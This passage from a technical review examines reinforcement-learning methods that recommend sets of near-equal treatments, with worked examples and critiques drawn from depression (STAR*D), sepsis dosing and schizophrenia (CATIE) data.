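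At ε = 0.05 this doesn't affect the size of the result, because the search still finds the other policy with four actions. At ε = 0.045 the minimum total rises to 95.5, which rules out that policy, whose worst total is 95.2. The search would then return the conservative policy, with three permitted actions, although {a, b, c} followed by {a} has four and a worst total of 96. The search always returns a policy that meets the guarantee, but it may not return the largest one. In this example, starting from the best single-action policy instead fixes the problem.

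### When states never recur

In depression treatment, a patient who has moved on to the third treatment never returns to the second. Milani Fard and Pineau proved that such problems allow a shorter search. The worst-case values of the actions in a state depend only on the sets permitted in later states, so once those sets are fixed, the ranking of the actions is fixed too. A policy that permits one action can also permit every better action in that state without lowering the worst-case value. The search therefore needs to try adding only the best action that is not yet in the set. In state 1 of the example, it would try adding c before b, and would never test a set that contains b but not c.

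This reduces the running time to roughly |S|^d, which is still exponential in d because the margin must still be divided between states. The shortcut can fail where states recur, because permitting an action may change the values of the other actions in the same state and so change their ranking.

Milani Fard and Pineau considered problems with a few hundred state-action pairs manageable, and thought that this covered many medical decisions. Tang and colleagues later used a sepsis model with 750 states and 25 doses, which gives up to 18,750 pairs. They criticised the exhaustive search because the computation it requires grows exponentially, and replaced it with a faster near-greedy rule.

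### The depression trial

The data came from STAR*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression), which enrolled 4,041 outpatients in the United States and offered each up to four treatments in sequence.

Every patient began with the antidepressant citalopram, as *Restoring STAR*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes. Those who did not recover or could not tolerate the drug had seven options at the second step. They could switch to one of three other antidepressants or to cognitive therapy, a talking treatment, or they could stay on citalopram and add bupropion, buspirone or cognitive therapy.

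Milani Fard and Pineau described each patient by treatment step and by a symptom score divided into four ranges, which gives 16 states. With 19 treatments across the whole trial, there are 304 state-action pairs. The reward was 1 if the patient reached remission and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the estimated chance of remission. They estimated the transition and remission probabilities by counting cases in the trial records.

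The table shows their results for the second step. The ε = 0 column gives the single best treatment, and each of the other columns lists only the treatments that the search added as the margin grew.

| Symptom score | ε = 0 | Added at 0.01 | Added at 0.015 | Added at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | Cognitive therapy | – | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram + buspirone |
| 9–11 | Citalopram + bupropion | – | Citalopram + cognitive therapy | – |
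| 12–15 | Venlafaxine | – | Citalopram + buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16–27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram + cognitive therapy | – | – |
| Running time | 1.4 s | 3.5 s | 12.3 s | 118.7 s |

The number of permitted treatments over the four ranges rises from 4 to 11, out of a possible 28. A margin of 2% is enough to give a choice in every range. In theory, the sacrifice is also small. If the best plan leads to remission in 60% of patients, the worst plan permitted at ε = 0.02 does so in 58.8%. The search takes exponential time, and it runs 34 times as long at ε = 0.02 as at 0.01.

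### How large should the margin be?

Milani Fard and Pineau called the choice of ε an open question and suggested giving doctors the full table. A doctor who wanted to rely on the system would use a column with a small margin, and one who trusted their own assessment more would use a column with a larger margin.

This is convenient, but it can break the guarantee if the doctor changes columns during treatment. In the two-decision example, the largest policy at ε = 0.045 permits b in state 1, and one of the largest at ε = 0.05 permits b in state 2. A doctor who used the stricter column first and the looser one second could choose b both times and end with 94, below the minimum for either column. In the depression table, each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the second step alone shows no such conflict. A system that offered several margins would need to check that the larger sets contained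 the smaller ones at every step.

The allowed loss, ε, can be a fraction of the best achievable value or a fixed amount. Milani Fard and Pineau chose a fraction because it gave "cleaner derivations", and Tang and colleagues later gave a medical reason. Suppose one patient's best chance of recovery is 60% and another's is 10%. A fixed allowance of five percentage points could reduce the first patient's chance by a twelfth and the second's by half. A 5% fraction allows losses of three points and half a point, respectively. The fraction protects the sicker patient better, but it also leaves that patient with fewer options, and someone who is unlikely to recover may care more than others about side effects.

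With either version of the margin, a doctor still has to judge how much a loss matters. The doctor can weigh a 1.2-point reduction in the chance of remission against a treatment's side effects only if the system displays the reduction, but the table lists the treatments without their values.

### What the trial data can support

The trial data are far too sparse to resolve a margin of one or two percentage points. *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction*, another analysis of the trial, had complete data for 2,280 patients at the first step, 731 at the second, 188 at the third and 54 at the fourth. If the 731 second-step patients were spread evenly over the four score ranges and seven options, each combination would have about 26. At a remission rate of 30%, an estimate from 26 patients has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

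Milani Fard and Pineau needed fewer measurements per patient and may have had more cases, but still far too few to detect small differences between treatments. By the formula used earlier for Tang's three treatments, a trial would need about 33,000 patients per treatment to detect a difference of one percentage point near 30%. Chance could therefore easily explain why sertraline enters the set for the mildest range at 0.015 and bupropion only at 0.02. The guarantee holds for the estimated model, and the table doesn't show how inaccurate that model may be.

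In the 2008 paper, Milani Fard and Pineau tested how sensitive their method is to errors by adding random noise to the rewards in small artificial problems and counting how many state-action pairs entered or left the policy. The policy changed somewhat but not drastically, even when the noise was about as large as the rewards. However, they expressed the change as a percentage of all pairs, including pairs the policy never permitted, which makes the sets look more stable than a percentage of permitted actions would. They left the use of sets to express statistical uncertainty for later work.

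Another problem is how patients were assigned to treatments. The trial was randomised, but patients could refuse treatments they did not want, and only 1.5% were open to all seven. Xu and colleagues report that too few patients accepted cognitive therapy for the trial's investigators to include it in their main analyses. Yet cognitive therapy alone is the table's recommendation for both the mildest and the most severe range, and at ε = 0.02 cognitive therapy appears in every range, alone or with citalopram.

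Patients who switched drugs were also more depressed on average, and had suffered more side effects from citalopram, than those who added a second drug to it. Only 4% of patients agreed to be randomised between the two strategies, so the investigators did not compare them directly. Some of the sets still depend on such a comparison. For scores of 12 to 15, for example, the options include switching to venlafaxine and adding buspirone to citalopram. Grouping patients by symptom score removes part of the difference in severity, but not the differences in side effects or preferences.

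There is other evidence that some of these treatments have similar effects. *Learning Optimal Group-structured Individualized Treatment Rules with Many Treatments* (Ma, Zeng and Liu, 2023) cites earlier studies that divide the seven options into those that include an SSRI (the class of antidepressants that includes citalopram and sertraline) and those that do not, with similar effects within each group. The sets in the table do not follow this division. For example, the set for the mildest range at ε = 0.015 contains only one treatment from each group.

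### What the state leaves out

The state does not record which treatments a patient has already tried. Two patients with the same score at the third step are identical in the model, even if venlafaxine failed for one and citalopram with bupropion failed for the other. The state also does not record side effects. For scores of 9 to 11, both treatments permitted at ε = 0.02 keep the patient on citalopram, so a patient who stopped taking citalopram because of its side effects would have no usable option.

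A more detailed state definition would fix this but leave even fewer patients in each state. Sixteen states may already be too many for the data at the fourth step.

The choice of symptom score matters as well. Milani Fard and Pineau used the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology, which clinics administered during visits to guide treatment. Xu and colleagues point out that the trial's protocol prohibited using the clinic scores to report research outcomes, because the assessments were not blinded. The trial's investigators had reported remission rates of 39.0% for adding bupropion and 32.9% for adding buspirone, based on the self-rated version of the inventory. When Xu and colleagues excluded patients who did not meet the trial's criteria and used the blinded scale that the protocol specified, the rates fell to 25.0% and 25.8%, which did not differ significantly.

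The same reanalysis illustrates why near-equal treatments are worth showing to a doctor. New suicidal thoughts appeared in 3.6% of the patients who added bupropion and 13.9% of those who added buspirone. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference and called for replication. If the difference is real, a policy that maximised remission might recommend buspirone for its 0.8-point advantage, while a doctor who saw both options could choose bupropion as the safer one. The doctor would have to know about the difference from another source, because the model's reward counts only remission.

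### Do doctors choose the worst option?

The worst-case assumption seems unfair to doctors, and it excludes treatments that would do little harm in practice. If the user in the two-decision example chose at random from all five actions, the expected total would be 96.7, which is above 95, so no action would need to be forbidden. A doctor with information about the patient that the model lacks might even do better than the model's best policy.

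However, low-value choices can be deliberate. Suppose b is gentler but slightly less effective in both states. A patient who prefers it at the first decision will probably prefer it at the second too, and will then receive the worst total, 94. Milani Fard and Pineau wanted sets to leave room for preferences about side effects and expense, so they had good reason to cover cases where a doctor's or patient's consistent preference can lead to the worst total.

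Lizotte and Laber (2016) note in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* that the guarantee is possible because Milani Fard and Pineau consider a single reward function. With one reward, treatments can be ranked from best to worst. If side effects also counted, the treatment with the lowest chance of remission might be the best one for a particular patient, so ranking last on remission would be little evidence of harm.

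An alternative is to model how doctors choose, as Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues do with a choice function. This could permit larger sets, but it requires evidence about how doctors choose from a set. The depression trial provides no such evidence, and Milani Fard and Pineau's only experiment with people was a web-navigation game. The worst-case guarantee doesn't need this evidence, because it holds however the doctor chooses, provided that the estimated values are right. In the depression data, assuming the worst choices protects against a loss of up to 2% of the best value, but the estimates may be wrong by several times as much.

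## Sepsis dosing: learning sets of near-equal doses from patient records

Milani Fard and Pineau's search is slow and needs a complete model of the disease, including every transition probability. In 2020, Tang and colleagues published a method that learns directly from treatment records and works on problems as large as the AI Clinician's. It keeps the worst-case value and the fractional margin from the depression work, but replaces the search with a simple rule for each state.

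### The near-greedy rule

An ordinary policy is called greedy because it takes the action with the highest value. The near-greedy rule permits every action that comes close enough:

Π(s) = {a : QΠ(s,a) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗(s)}

QΠ(s,a) is the same worst-case value as before. The definition is circular, because the set in one state depends on the sets in the states that follow. If no state recurs, a designer can compute the sets by working backwards from the last decision.

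The rule permits fewer actions than the simple recipe based on Q∗ and usually more than the conservative rule, because it counts exactly the loss that the later sets allow. In the two-decision example from the depression work, it permits a and c at the first decision and a and b at the second.

Because the rule works backwards, later decisions can use up the margin before earlier ones are considered. Suppose the only reward is survival, worth 100, and at the last decision two doses lead to survival rates of 90% and 85.5%. With ε = 0.05 both are acceptable, but the second uses up the whole margin. If the previous decision always leads to this state, only doses tied for best can be acceptable at that earlier decision. A doctor might prefer to have the choice earlier, but the rule cannot restrict the later decision to allow this. For the same reason, it never finds the other four-action policy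 in the two-decision example, which permits all three actions at the first decision and only action a at the second.

### Learning from one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning estimates values without a model of the transitions. After each observed step, it moves the estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Q-learning, the best-known version, uses the estimate for the highest-valued action in the next state, while Tang and colleagues' algorithm usually uses the estimate for the worst acceptable action.

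The algorithm needs V∗ before it starts, so the researchers first run ordinary Q-learning to estimate it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set Q(s,a) to 0 for every state and action.
2. Begin an episode, such as one patient's stay, in some state s.
3. Choose an action a with an exploratory policy, which usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes tries another. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
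4. Form a provisional set for s′ from every action a′ with Q(s′,a′) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗(s′).
5. If the set contains any actions, the target is r + γ times the lowest Q(s′,a′) in the set.
6. If the set is empty, the target is r + γ times the highest Q(s′,a′) among all actions.
7. Add α × (target − Q(s,a)) to Q(s,a), where the step size α lies between 0 and 1.
8. Continue from s′ until the episode ends, then begin another.

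When training ends, the final estimates determine the set for each state by the same threshold.

Suppose that V∗(s′) is 80 and ε is 0.05. An action then needs a value of at least 76 to enter the provisional set. If three doses have estimates of 79, 77 and 70, the first two qualify, and the target uses the lower of their values, 77. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target is 76.2. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 70 for Q(s,a) then rises to 70.6.

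The fallback in step 6 lets learning start. At first every estimate is 0, so no action can reach a threshold of 76, and the set is empty and has no lowest value to use. The algorithm therefore behaves like ordinary Q-learning until some estimates come within 5% of V∗, when it switches to the more pessimistic target.

### When the rule has a solution

Tang and colleagues proved that exactly one near-greedy policy exists if no state can recur and no reward is negative. The proof works backwards from the end of treatment. If the later states already meet the guarantee, then

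QΠ(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ p(s′|s,a)V∗(s′) = ε r(s,a) + (1 − ε)Q∗(s,a)

Since r(s,a) is not negative, the right-hand side is at least (1 − ε)Q∗(s,a). For the best action, Q∗(s,a) equals V∗(s), so that action always qualifies and the set is never empty. The other permitted actions meet the threshold by definition, so the guarantee holds at this state too.

A second theorem states that under the same two conditions the algorithm's estimates converge to the values of this policy. The theorem also requires the usual assumptions of temporal-difference learning: rewards have bounded variance, the algorithm updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum.

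The paper gives a small example in which states can recur and no solution exists. Moving right from the first of two states leads to the second, and moving right again ends the episode with a reward of 1. Moving left from the second state leads back to the first. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, moving left is worth 0.81 if the user moves right afterwards. This is above the minimum of 0.8, so the set should include the left move. But if the set includes it, a user could alternate between the two states forever without reward, so the move's worst-case value is 0 and the set should exclude it.

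Negative rewards can also leave a state without a solution. Suppose the best dose leads nine times in ten to a state where survival is certain under the best treatment, and otherwise to certain death. With rewards of +100 and −100 and no discounting, its value is 80, and the minimum at ε = 0.05 is 76. If the set in the good state uses the full margin, the worst-case value there is 95. The best dose then has a worst-case value of 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 100 = 75.5, so even it falls below the minimum. With rewards of 100 and 0, its worst-case value and the minimum are both 85.5, so it qualifies.

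The researchers also tested a version of the rule that knows the transition probabilities on problems where states recur. On a five-state chain where half the actions lead backwards, the sets converged at margins up to 0.1 but not at 0.2. When they converged, they contained as many actions in total as the sets from Milani Fard and Pineau's exact integer program. More generally, the method became unstable when the margin was large or the discount factor was close to 1. On a chain without backward steps, it always converged, and its sets contained at most one action fewer than the integer program's.

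The sepsis model breaks both conditions, because patients can return to an earlier cluster and the reward for death is −100. It also has a discount factor of 0.99. Tang and colleagues suggest adding the time to the state so that no state can recur. With eighteen time steps, that would increase the number of states from 750 to 13,500, with an average of about 15 recorded decisions in each. Changing the reward for death to 0 would remove the other problem without reducing the number of decisions per state.

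### Other ways to form the sets

FrozenLake is a standard test problem in which a character must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into the water. Tang and colleagues added tiny rewards to each move so that routes of equal length differed slightly in value. On an eight-by-eight grid, the near-greedy algorithm found several routes and stayed within the margin. The conservative rule found no alternatives. The simple recipe based on Q∗ exceeded the margin when ε was below 0.04, but permitted only slightly more actions.

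They rejected thresholds on a stochastic policy but did not include them in these tests. Maximum-entropy methods show why such a threshold cannot replace a margin on value. These methods reward a policy for varying its choices, and typically give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the policy favours better actions.

With T = 1, a dose two points worse than its only alternative has a probability of 12%. If it is two points worse than each of 24 alternatives, its probability is 0.6%. If all 25 doses are equally good, each has a probability of 4%. A threshold of 5% would therefore keep the inferior dose in the first case and reject all 25 equally good doses in the last. Tuning the threshold cannot solve this, because the probabilities depend on the number of alternatives.

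### Dose sets for 20,940 patients

Tang and colleagues selected and prepared the sepsis records as Komorowski and colleagues had. Of the 20,940 patients, 2,883 (13.8%) died in hospital. The reward was +100 for survival to discharge and −100 for death in hospital, with no reward before the end of the stay. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 paper, describes this type of reward as simpler and less prone to misspecification than one based on an organ-failure score. However, a single reward at the end makes learning less efficient and value estimates more variable.

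On a critical care physician's advice, the researchers changed the five levels of fluid given over four hours to none, under 500 mL, 500 mL to 1 litre, 1 to 2 litres, and over 2 litres. In each state they allowed only doses that doctors had given at least five times, or the most common dose if none met this minimum. Because the algorithm could not try new doses on patients, it replayed stays drawn at random from the 70% of patients in the training set. Over a million episodes, it replayed each stay about 68 times on average.

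The researchers trained until the value estimates levelled off, which may have happened because the steps had become too small to change them. They reduced the step size exponentially, so the step sizes have a finite sum, which violates a condition of the convergence theorem.

With ε = 0.05, half the states had more than one acceptable dose. The most common recommendations were fluids without vasopressors, and doses with similar amounts of fluid often appeared in the same set. When the best dose combined a little fluid with a vasopressor, the alternatives tended to have similar vasopressor levels. In their conference talk, Tang and colleagues showed one fluid dose to which three other levels were near-equal in 35%, 20% and 16% of cases.

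Sets might help with a practical problem raised in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which uses real medical data to build a test problem for learning algorithms. Doctors should change vasopressor doses gradually, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A policy based only on the current state may jump between very different doses. Given a set, a doctor could choose the dose closest to the patient's current one. But the sets do not always form a continuous range, partly because rare doses are excluded, and they don't depend on the current dose. *ICU-Sepsis* warns against using its model to draw conclusions about treating real patients.

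### What choosing from the sets might cost

To evaluate the sets, Tang and colleagues spread 99% of the probability over the recommended doses in each state, softening the policy as Komorowski and colleagues had softened the AI Clinician's. They used a doubly robust estimator, which uses importance weights to correct errors in a model's predicted outcomes. The estimate is accurate if either the model or the weights are right. A second version rescales the weights as weighted importance sampling does.

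| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Single best dose | 91.6 ± 0.31 | 92.2 ± 0.23 |
| Sets at ε = 0.05 | 84.3 ± 0.63 | 89.7 ± 0.32 |
| Loss from using sets | 8.0% | 2.7% |

The doctors' recorded treatment scored 73.1 ± 0.97. Tang and colleagues described the loss as "approximately 5–8%" and said it closely matched the 5% margin. But the table shows a loss of about 3% to 8%, with one estimate below the margin and the other above it. The two estimates for the sets differ by 5.4 points, more than eight times the larger standard error. The standard errors come from resampling the test patients, so they don't reflect errors in the model or the weights.

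Neither figure directly tests the worst-case guarantee, because the evaluation assumes a random choice from each set. A random choice should lose less than the worst choice, so if the 8% estimate is right, the sets did not stay within the margin. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues later formalised this kind of evaluation, with actions chosen uniformly at random, and showed that it gives a lower bound on the real value if experts choose better than at random.

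An 8% loss may also be larger than it sounds. The doctors' score is close to the 72.5 that a mortality of 13.8% implies without discounting. If the other estimates are on the same scale, mortality by the first estimator is about 4% with the single best dose and 8% with the sets, so deaths nearly double. By the second estimator, it rises from about 4% to 5%. All of these rates are far below the doctors' 13%, and they are implausible for the same reasons as the AI Clinician's score.

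The researchers acknowledge the limits of off-policy evaluation, citing the 2018 paper from Gottesman's group, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They nevertheless report a large effective sample size, 2,801 of 4,189 test patients. This figure counts every patient whose stay was usable, regardless of how little weight that patient had. The usual formula accounts for unequal weights and could give a far smaller number. Matsson and colleagues' results for similar data suggest that a policy offering several common doses would have a larger effective sample size under the usual formula than a single-dose policy, but the count of usable patients is not enough to confirm this.

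### Why sicker patients had fewer options

Tang and colleagues divided the states into four groups by V∗ and found that the healthier groups had larger sets on average. They suggested that the choice of dose affects the outcome less when a patient is stable. Their explanation is medically plausible, but the margin would produce some of this pattern even if dose mattered equally for all patients.

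With a reward of +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, a 95% survival rate has a value of 95 − 5 = 90. A 5% margin allows a loss of 4.5 points of value, which equals 2.25 percentage points of survival because each percentage point is worth two points of value. At 55% survival, the value is 10 and the same margin allows a loss of only 0.25 percentage points. The table extends this calculation, which is not in the paper, to other survival rates and margins.

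| Survival with the best dose | Permitted loss, rewards +100/−100 | Permitted loss, rewards 100/0 | Fixed margin of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.25 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 40% | none | 2.00 | 2.5 |

The choice between the two reward scales has no medical meaning, and without discounting, both rank the doses identically. But the choice changes how much a near-equal dose may lower the chance of survival. The allowed drop for the healthiest patients in the table is nine times that for patients at 55% survival on the first scale, but only 1.7 times on the second. Below 50% survival, V∗ is negative on the first scale, so no dose can reach the threshold. Tang and colleagues used the greedy target for these states during training, so these patients effectively had no near-equal alternatives.

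Repeating the analysis with rewards of 100 and 0, or with a fixed margin, would show how much of the pattern remains. Reporting each set's size as a share of the doses available in that state would also help, since doctors may have used a wider range of doses for some groups than for others.

Tang and colleagues preferred a fractional margin because it protects sicker patients better, but this depends on measuring the loss as a fraction of the patient's chance of survival. The fractional margin allows the largest increase in mortality for the healthiest patients. On the first scale, it allows a 5% risk of death to rise to 7.25%, an increase of nearly half, but a 45% risk to rise only to 45.25%.

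The fixed, or additive, margin in the comparison was unusually strict. To keep the total loss within ε times the largest value, it limits the loss at each decision to ε(1 − γ) times that value. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a largest value of 100, the limit is 0.05 points per decision, or 0.025 percentage points of survival. The formula covers treatment that never ends. For a stay of at most eighteen decisions, the margin could be about 0.3 points per decision, six times as large, and still keep the total loss within the same limit.

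### The highest doses and no treatment

In these sets, very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors often counted as near-equal to giving neither, which looks alarming. This may be because, as Tang and colleagues suggested, doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who may be so ill that "doing 'everything' or 'nothing' leads to a similar outcome".

The margin makes this explanation less likely. In a state where most patients die even with the best treatment, V∗ is negative and no pair of doses can count as near-equal. Where 55% survive with the best treatment, the survival rates for the two doses would have to be within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. Most of these pairs must therefore come from states where the model estimates a good chance of survival. The explanation could still hold if the model greatly overestimates V∗ for very sick patients, which is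 possible with so few examples of each dose.

Another possible explanation is confounding by severity. As *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes, doctors traditionally give fluids first and add vasopressors if these don't resolve the shock. Patients with septic shock, who need vasopressors to maintain their blood pressure, have a hospital mortality of over 40%. A high vasopressor dose is therefore a sign that the patient is very ill, sometimes more so than the 48 recorded variables show.

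Suppose one cluster contains two kinds of patient whom the model cannot tell apart. The milder cases have a survival rate of 80% without treatment and 90% with it. The severe cases have a rate of 60% without treatment and 80% with it. If doctors recognise the difference and treat only the severe cases, the recorded survival rate is 80% in both groups. The model therefore rates high doses and no treatment as equally good, although treatment helps everyone and withholding it from the severe cases would lower their survival rate by 20 percentage points.

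The published results cannot show which explanation is right. Both may contribute, and so could chance, since high doses are rare. Adding "no treatment" to the set does little harm if the patient is beyond help, but if confounding hides the benefit of treatment, the set presents a dangerous option as acceptable. A doctor who sees how ill the patient is may reject that option, but the worst-case guarantee is supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

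Sepsis models generally assume no hidden confounding, which *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls "rarely true". *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) warns that policies learned under this assumption can do harm. It proposes comparing a new policy with a baseline under the worst case in a range of assumptions about how patients got their treatments. A similar check could remove doses from a set if moderate hidden differences in severity would make them unacceptable.

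### Later methods

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) uses statistical confidence instead of a margin to decide which doses are acceptable. It uses data from 21,189 intensive-care stays in the same database and compares 30 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The method rejects a dose if its value is lower than the recommended dose's with 99% confidence, after correcting for multiple comparisons, and accepts the rest.

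By this test, 69.9% of the doctors' recorded decisions were suboptimal. The figure doesn't show how much worse those decisions were, since a test can detect even a trivial difference if the estimates are precise enough. A margin accounts for the size of the difference but not its uncertainty. Neither approach protects against confounding, and more data from the same source would only make a confounded estimate look more certain.

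Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, adapted the idea of a value margin to regression methods common in medical statistics. Tang and colleagues' algorithm includes an exploratory policy, but their sepsis study trained it on recorded stays of real patients, without any new interaction. Yazzourh and Moodie instead describe the method as online learning, tested in a simulated intensive-care setting.

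Their method handles negative values by basing the margin on the absolute value of the best estimate:

Q(s,a) ≥ max Q − ε|max Q|

The best action now always qualifies, but the permitted loss still depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. With rewards of +100 and −100 and ε = 0.05, a patient with a 50% chance of survival has a value of 0, so no loss is permitted. At a 20% chance of survival, the value is −60 and the permitted loss is 1.5 percentage points of survival. The margin is narrowest for patients with even odds and widens for both healthier and sicker patients. Yazzourh and Moodie avoid this problem in their single-decision example by using a fixed margin. They also suggest choosing ε so that a set share of patients receives more than one option.

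For a series of decisions, the method applies the margin only to the action values at the last decision. If at most three actions qualify for any patient, it builds three complete strategies, based on the best, second-best and third-best final values. For patients with fewer acceptable actions, it repeats the best value. Each strategy then uses its final values to choose the best action at every earlier decision. The doctor therefore chooses among a few complete plans rather than choosing freely at each step. Yazzourh and Moodie considered applying the margin at every decision, but the number of candidate strategies would grow exponentially.

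Yazzourh and Moodie tested the method on simulated chemotherapy with a choice of eleven doses each month for six months, training on 500 patients and testing on 5,000. Even at ε = 0.9, the strategies gave almost the same combined tumour size and toxicity as the optimal one. They took this to suggest that many strategies are nearly equal in value. But the strategies differ only in the final values from which they start, so they may have recommended almost the same doses. The simulation also describes each patient by only two measurements, tumour size and toxicity, and Yazzourh and Moodie leave tests on real patient records to future work.

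## Schizophrenia: outcomes that pull in different directions

The sets in the depression and sepsis work contain treatments that score almost equally on one measure. But with antipsychotics, one drug may control a patient's hallucinations and delusions much better while another causes much less weight gain, so which drug is better depends on how someone weighs symptom relief against weight gain.

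In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012; final version in *Biometrics*, 2014), Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson proposed returning both drugs in such cases. Statisticians use "dynamic treatment regime" to mean a policy that adjusts a patient's treatment over time. Researchers usually merge two outcomes into one score, but this requires an exchange rate, such as three units of side effects for one unit of effectiveness. Laber and colleagues argue that even if researchers could find the right rate for the average patient, future patients will have their own rates.

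### One treatment or both

In their method, clinicians name the smallest difference in each outcome that would make them change a patient's treatment if everything else were equal. These thresholds are ΔY for outcome Y and ΔZ for outcome Z. Clinicians can set each one without considering the other outcome, which is simpler than specifying an exchange rate.

For a patient with history h, let rY(h) be the expected value of Y under treatment A minus its expected value under treatment B, and let rZ(h) be the same difference for Z. Higher values are better for both outcomes. The rule recommends A alone if

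rY(h) ≥ ΔY and rZ(h) > −ΔZ, or

rZ(h) ≥ ΔZ and rY(h) > −ΔY

The rule returns only A if A is clearly better on one outcome and not clearly worse on the other. It returns only B if B meets the same condition relative to A, and otherwise it returns both.

In this invented example, Y is symptom relief, Z is control of body weight, and both thresholds are 5 points.

| Symptoms, A minus B | Body weight, A minus B | Recommended |
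|---|---|---|
| +8 | −2 | A |
| +8 | −7 | A or B |
| +3 | −2 | A or B |
| +4 | +4 | A or B |
| +5 | −4.9 | A |

The second row shows a real conflict, while the two treatments in the third hardly differ. A doctor cannot distinguish these cases using the set alone and also needs the estimated outcomes, which the method provides. In the fourth row, A is better on both outcomes, but the rule still returns both treatments because neither advantage reaches 5 points.

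The last row shows that the thresholds themselves impose a trade-off. The rule rejects B, although B is 4.9 points better on body weight. If the difference were 5 points, the rule would return both. A patient who cares twice as much about body weight as about symptoms would prefer B but would never see it.

### Choices that depend on later choices

The first of two decisions is harder because its results depend on what the doctor does at the second. Suppose starting with A leads to a later choice between C and D. The patient's expected final scores are 62 for symptoms and 40 for body weight after C, and 50 for each after D. Neither option is better on both scores, so the rule permits both. Starting with B leads to expected scores of 56 for symptoms and 44 for body weight.

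If the doctor would later choose C, A is 6 points better than B on symptoms and 4 points worse on body weight, so the rule returns only A. If the doctor would later choose D, A is 6 points worse on symptoms and 6 points better on body weight, so the rule returns both A and B. Ordinary Q-learning would assume that the doctor later takes the best action, but here no single action is best.

Laber and colleagues compute the first recommendation separately for each way a doctor might choose from the later sets, and then combine all the results. They wanted to keep as much choice as possible at the first decision while assuming as little as possible about the second. This is almost the reverse of Milani Fard and Pineau's worst-case rule. In the example, the combined set contains both A and B, even though a doctor who would always choose C gains nothing from seeing B.

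The number of ways to choose from the later sets grows exponentially with the number of patients, so Laber and colleagues consider only later rules that divide patients by a weighted sum of their measurements. They use a mixed-integer program to list every such rule that stays within the sets. This took less than a minute on a laptop.

### Results from two trials

The schizophrenia data came from CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), an 18-month American trial. In its first phase, most patients received one of five drugs at random. Patients who stopped taking their assigned drug could enter a second phase, which had one arm for those with unacceptable side effects and another for those whose symptoms had not improved enough.

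Laber and colleagues reduced each decision to two options. They used two outcomes, body mass index (BMI) and a standard score of psychotic symptoms. They converted both to percentiles so that higher was better, and set a threshold of 5 percentile points for each. The differences in the table follow from their published coefficients and apply to a patient with median symptoms and BMI.

| Decision | Comparison | Patients | Symptoms | BMI | Recommended |
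|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second phase, after side effects | Olanzapine against three other drugs | 295 | +6.5 | −8.0 | Both, for every patient |
| Second phase, after poor response | Clozapine against three other drugs | 56 | +18.6 | −2.2 | Clozapine for most patients, both for the slimmest quarter |
| First phase, under one later rule | Perphenazine against four newer drugs | 974 | −5.3 | +3.7 | Depends on the later rule |

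The olanzapine result is the clearest example of a conflict, but the data barely support it. The 95% confidence interval for the symptom advantage runs from about zero to 13 points. (The paper reports a p-value of 0.0054, but its estimate and standard error give about 0.054.) If the true advantage is below 5 points, the rule should drop olanzapine, since its disadvantage on BMI would remain. The method treats the estimates as exact, so the set does not reflect this uncertainty. The clozapine comparison also separates the slimmest quarter from everyone else using an interaction between BMI and treatment that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

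For the first phase, the program found 61,659 possible later rules. Laber and colleagues illustrated the result with one patient whose symptoms and BMI were worse than the median. Under the later rule in the table, perphenazine would leave this patient about 9.3 points worse on symptoms and 4.4 points better on BMI, so the recommendation would be the newer drugs alone. Some other later rules led to both options, so the final set contained both.

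Their other data came from a trial of nefazodone, an antidepressant, for chronic depression. They compared the drug alone with the drug plus cognitive behavioural therapy in 336 patients, using depression and physical functioning as the outcomes. The rule recommended the drug alone for only five patients, and the set included the combination for the rest. Therapy required up to two clinic visits a week, and Laber and colleagues gave this burden as their reason for asking who benefits from it. But they did not include the burden as an outcome, so it had no effect on the recommendations.

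### Policies that no other policy beats

Lizotte and Laber extended the approach in 2016 to any number of treatments and decisions. In their multi-objective Markov decision process, each action produces a list of rewards, one for each outcome. A policy is non-dominated, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one.

Lizotte and Laber give an example of four treatments with expected scores on two outcomes of (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). The first three are non-dominated, but no weighted average of the two outcomes would select the third, because it scores 4.9 under any weights and one of the first two always scores at least 5. They think a decision aid should still offer the third treatment, because some people would rather avoid a terrible result on either outcome.

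The scores are averages over patients, which weakens this argument. A treatment that gave half its patients scores of (9, 0.8) and the other half (0.8, 9) would also average (4.9, 4.9), even though no patient had a moderate result.

The fourth treatment is only 0.3 points worse than the third on both outcomes, and might be cheaper or suit a patient who is allergic to the third. To keep such options, Lizotte and Laber define "practical domination". One treatment practically dominates another if it is better by more than the threshold on at least one outcome and not worse by more than the threshold on any. With two treatments, this is the same as the earlier rule, except when a difference falls exactly on a threshold.

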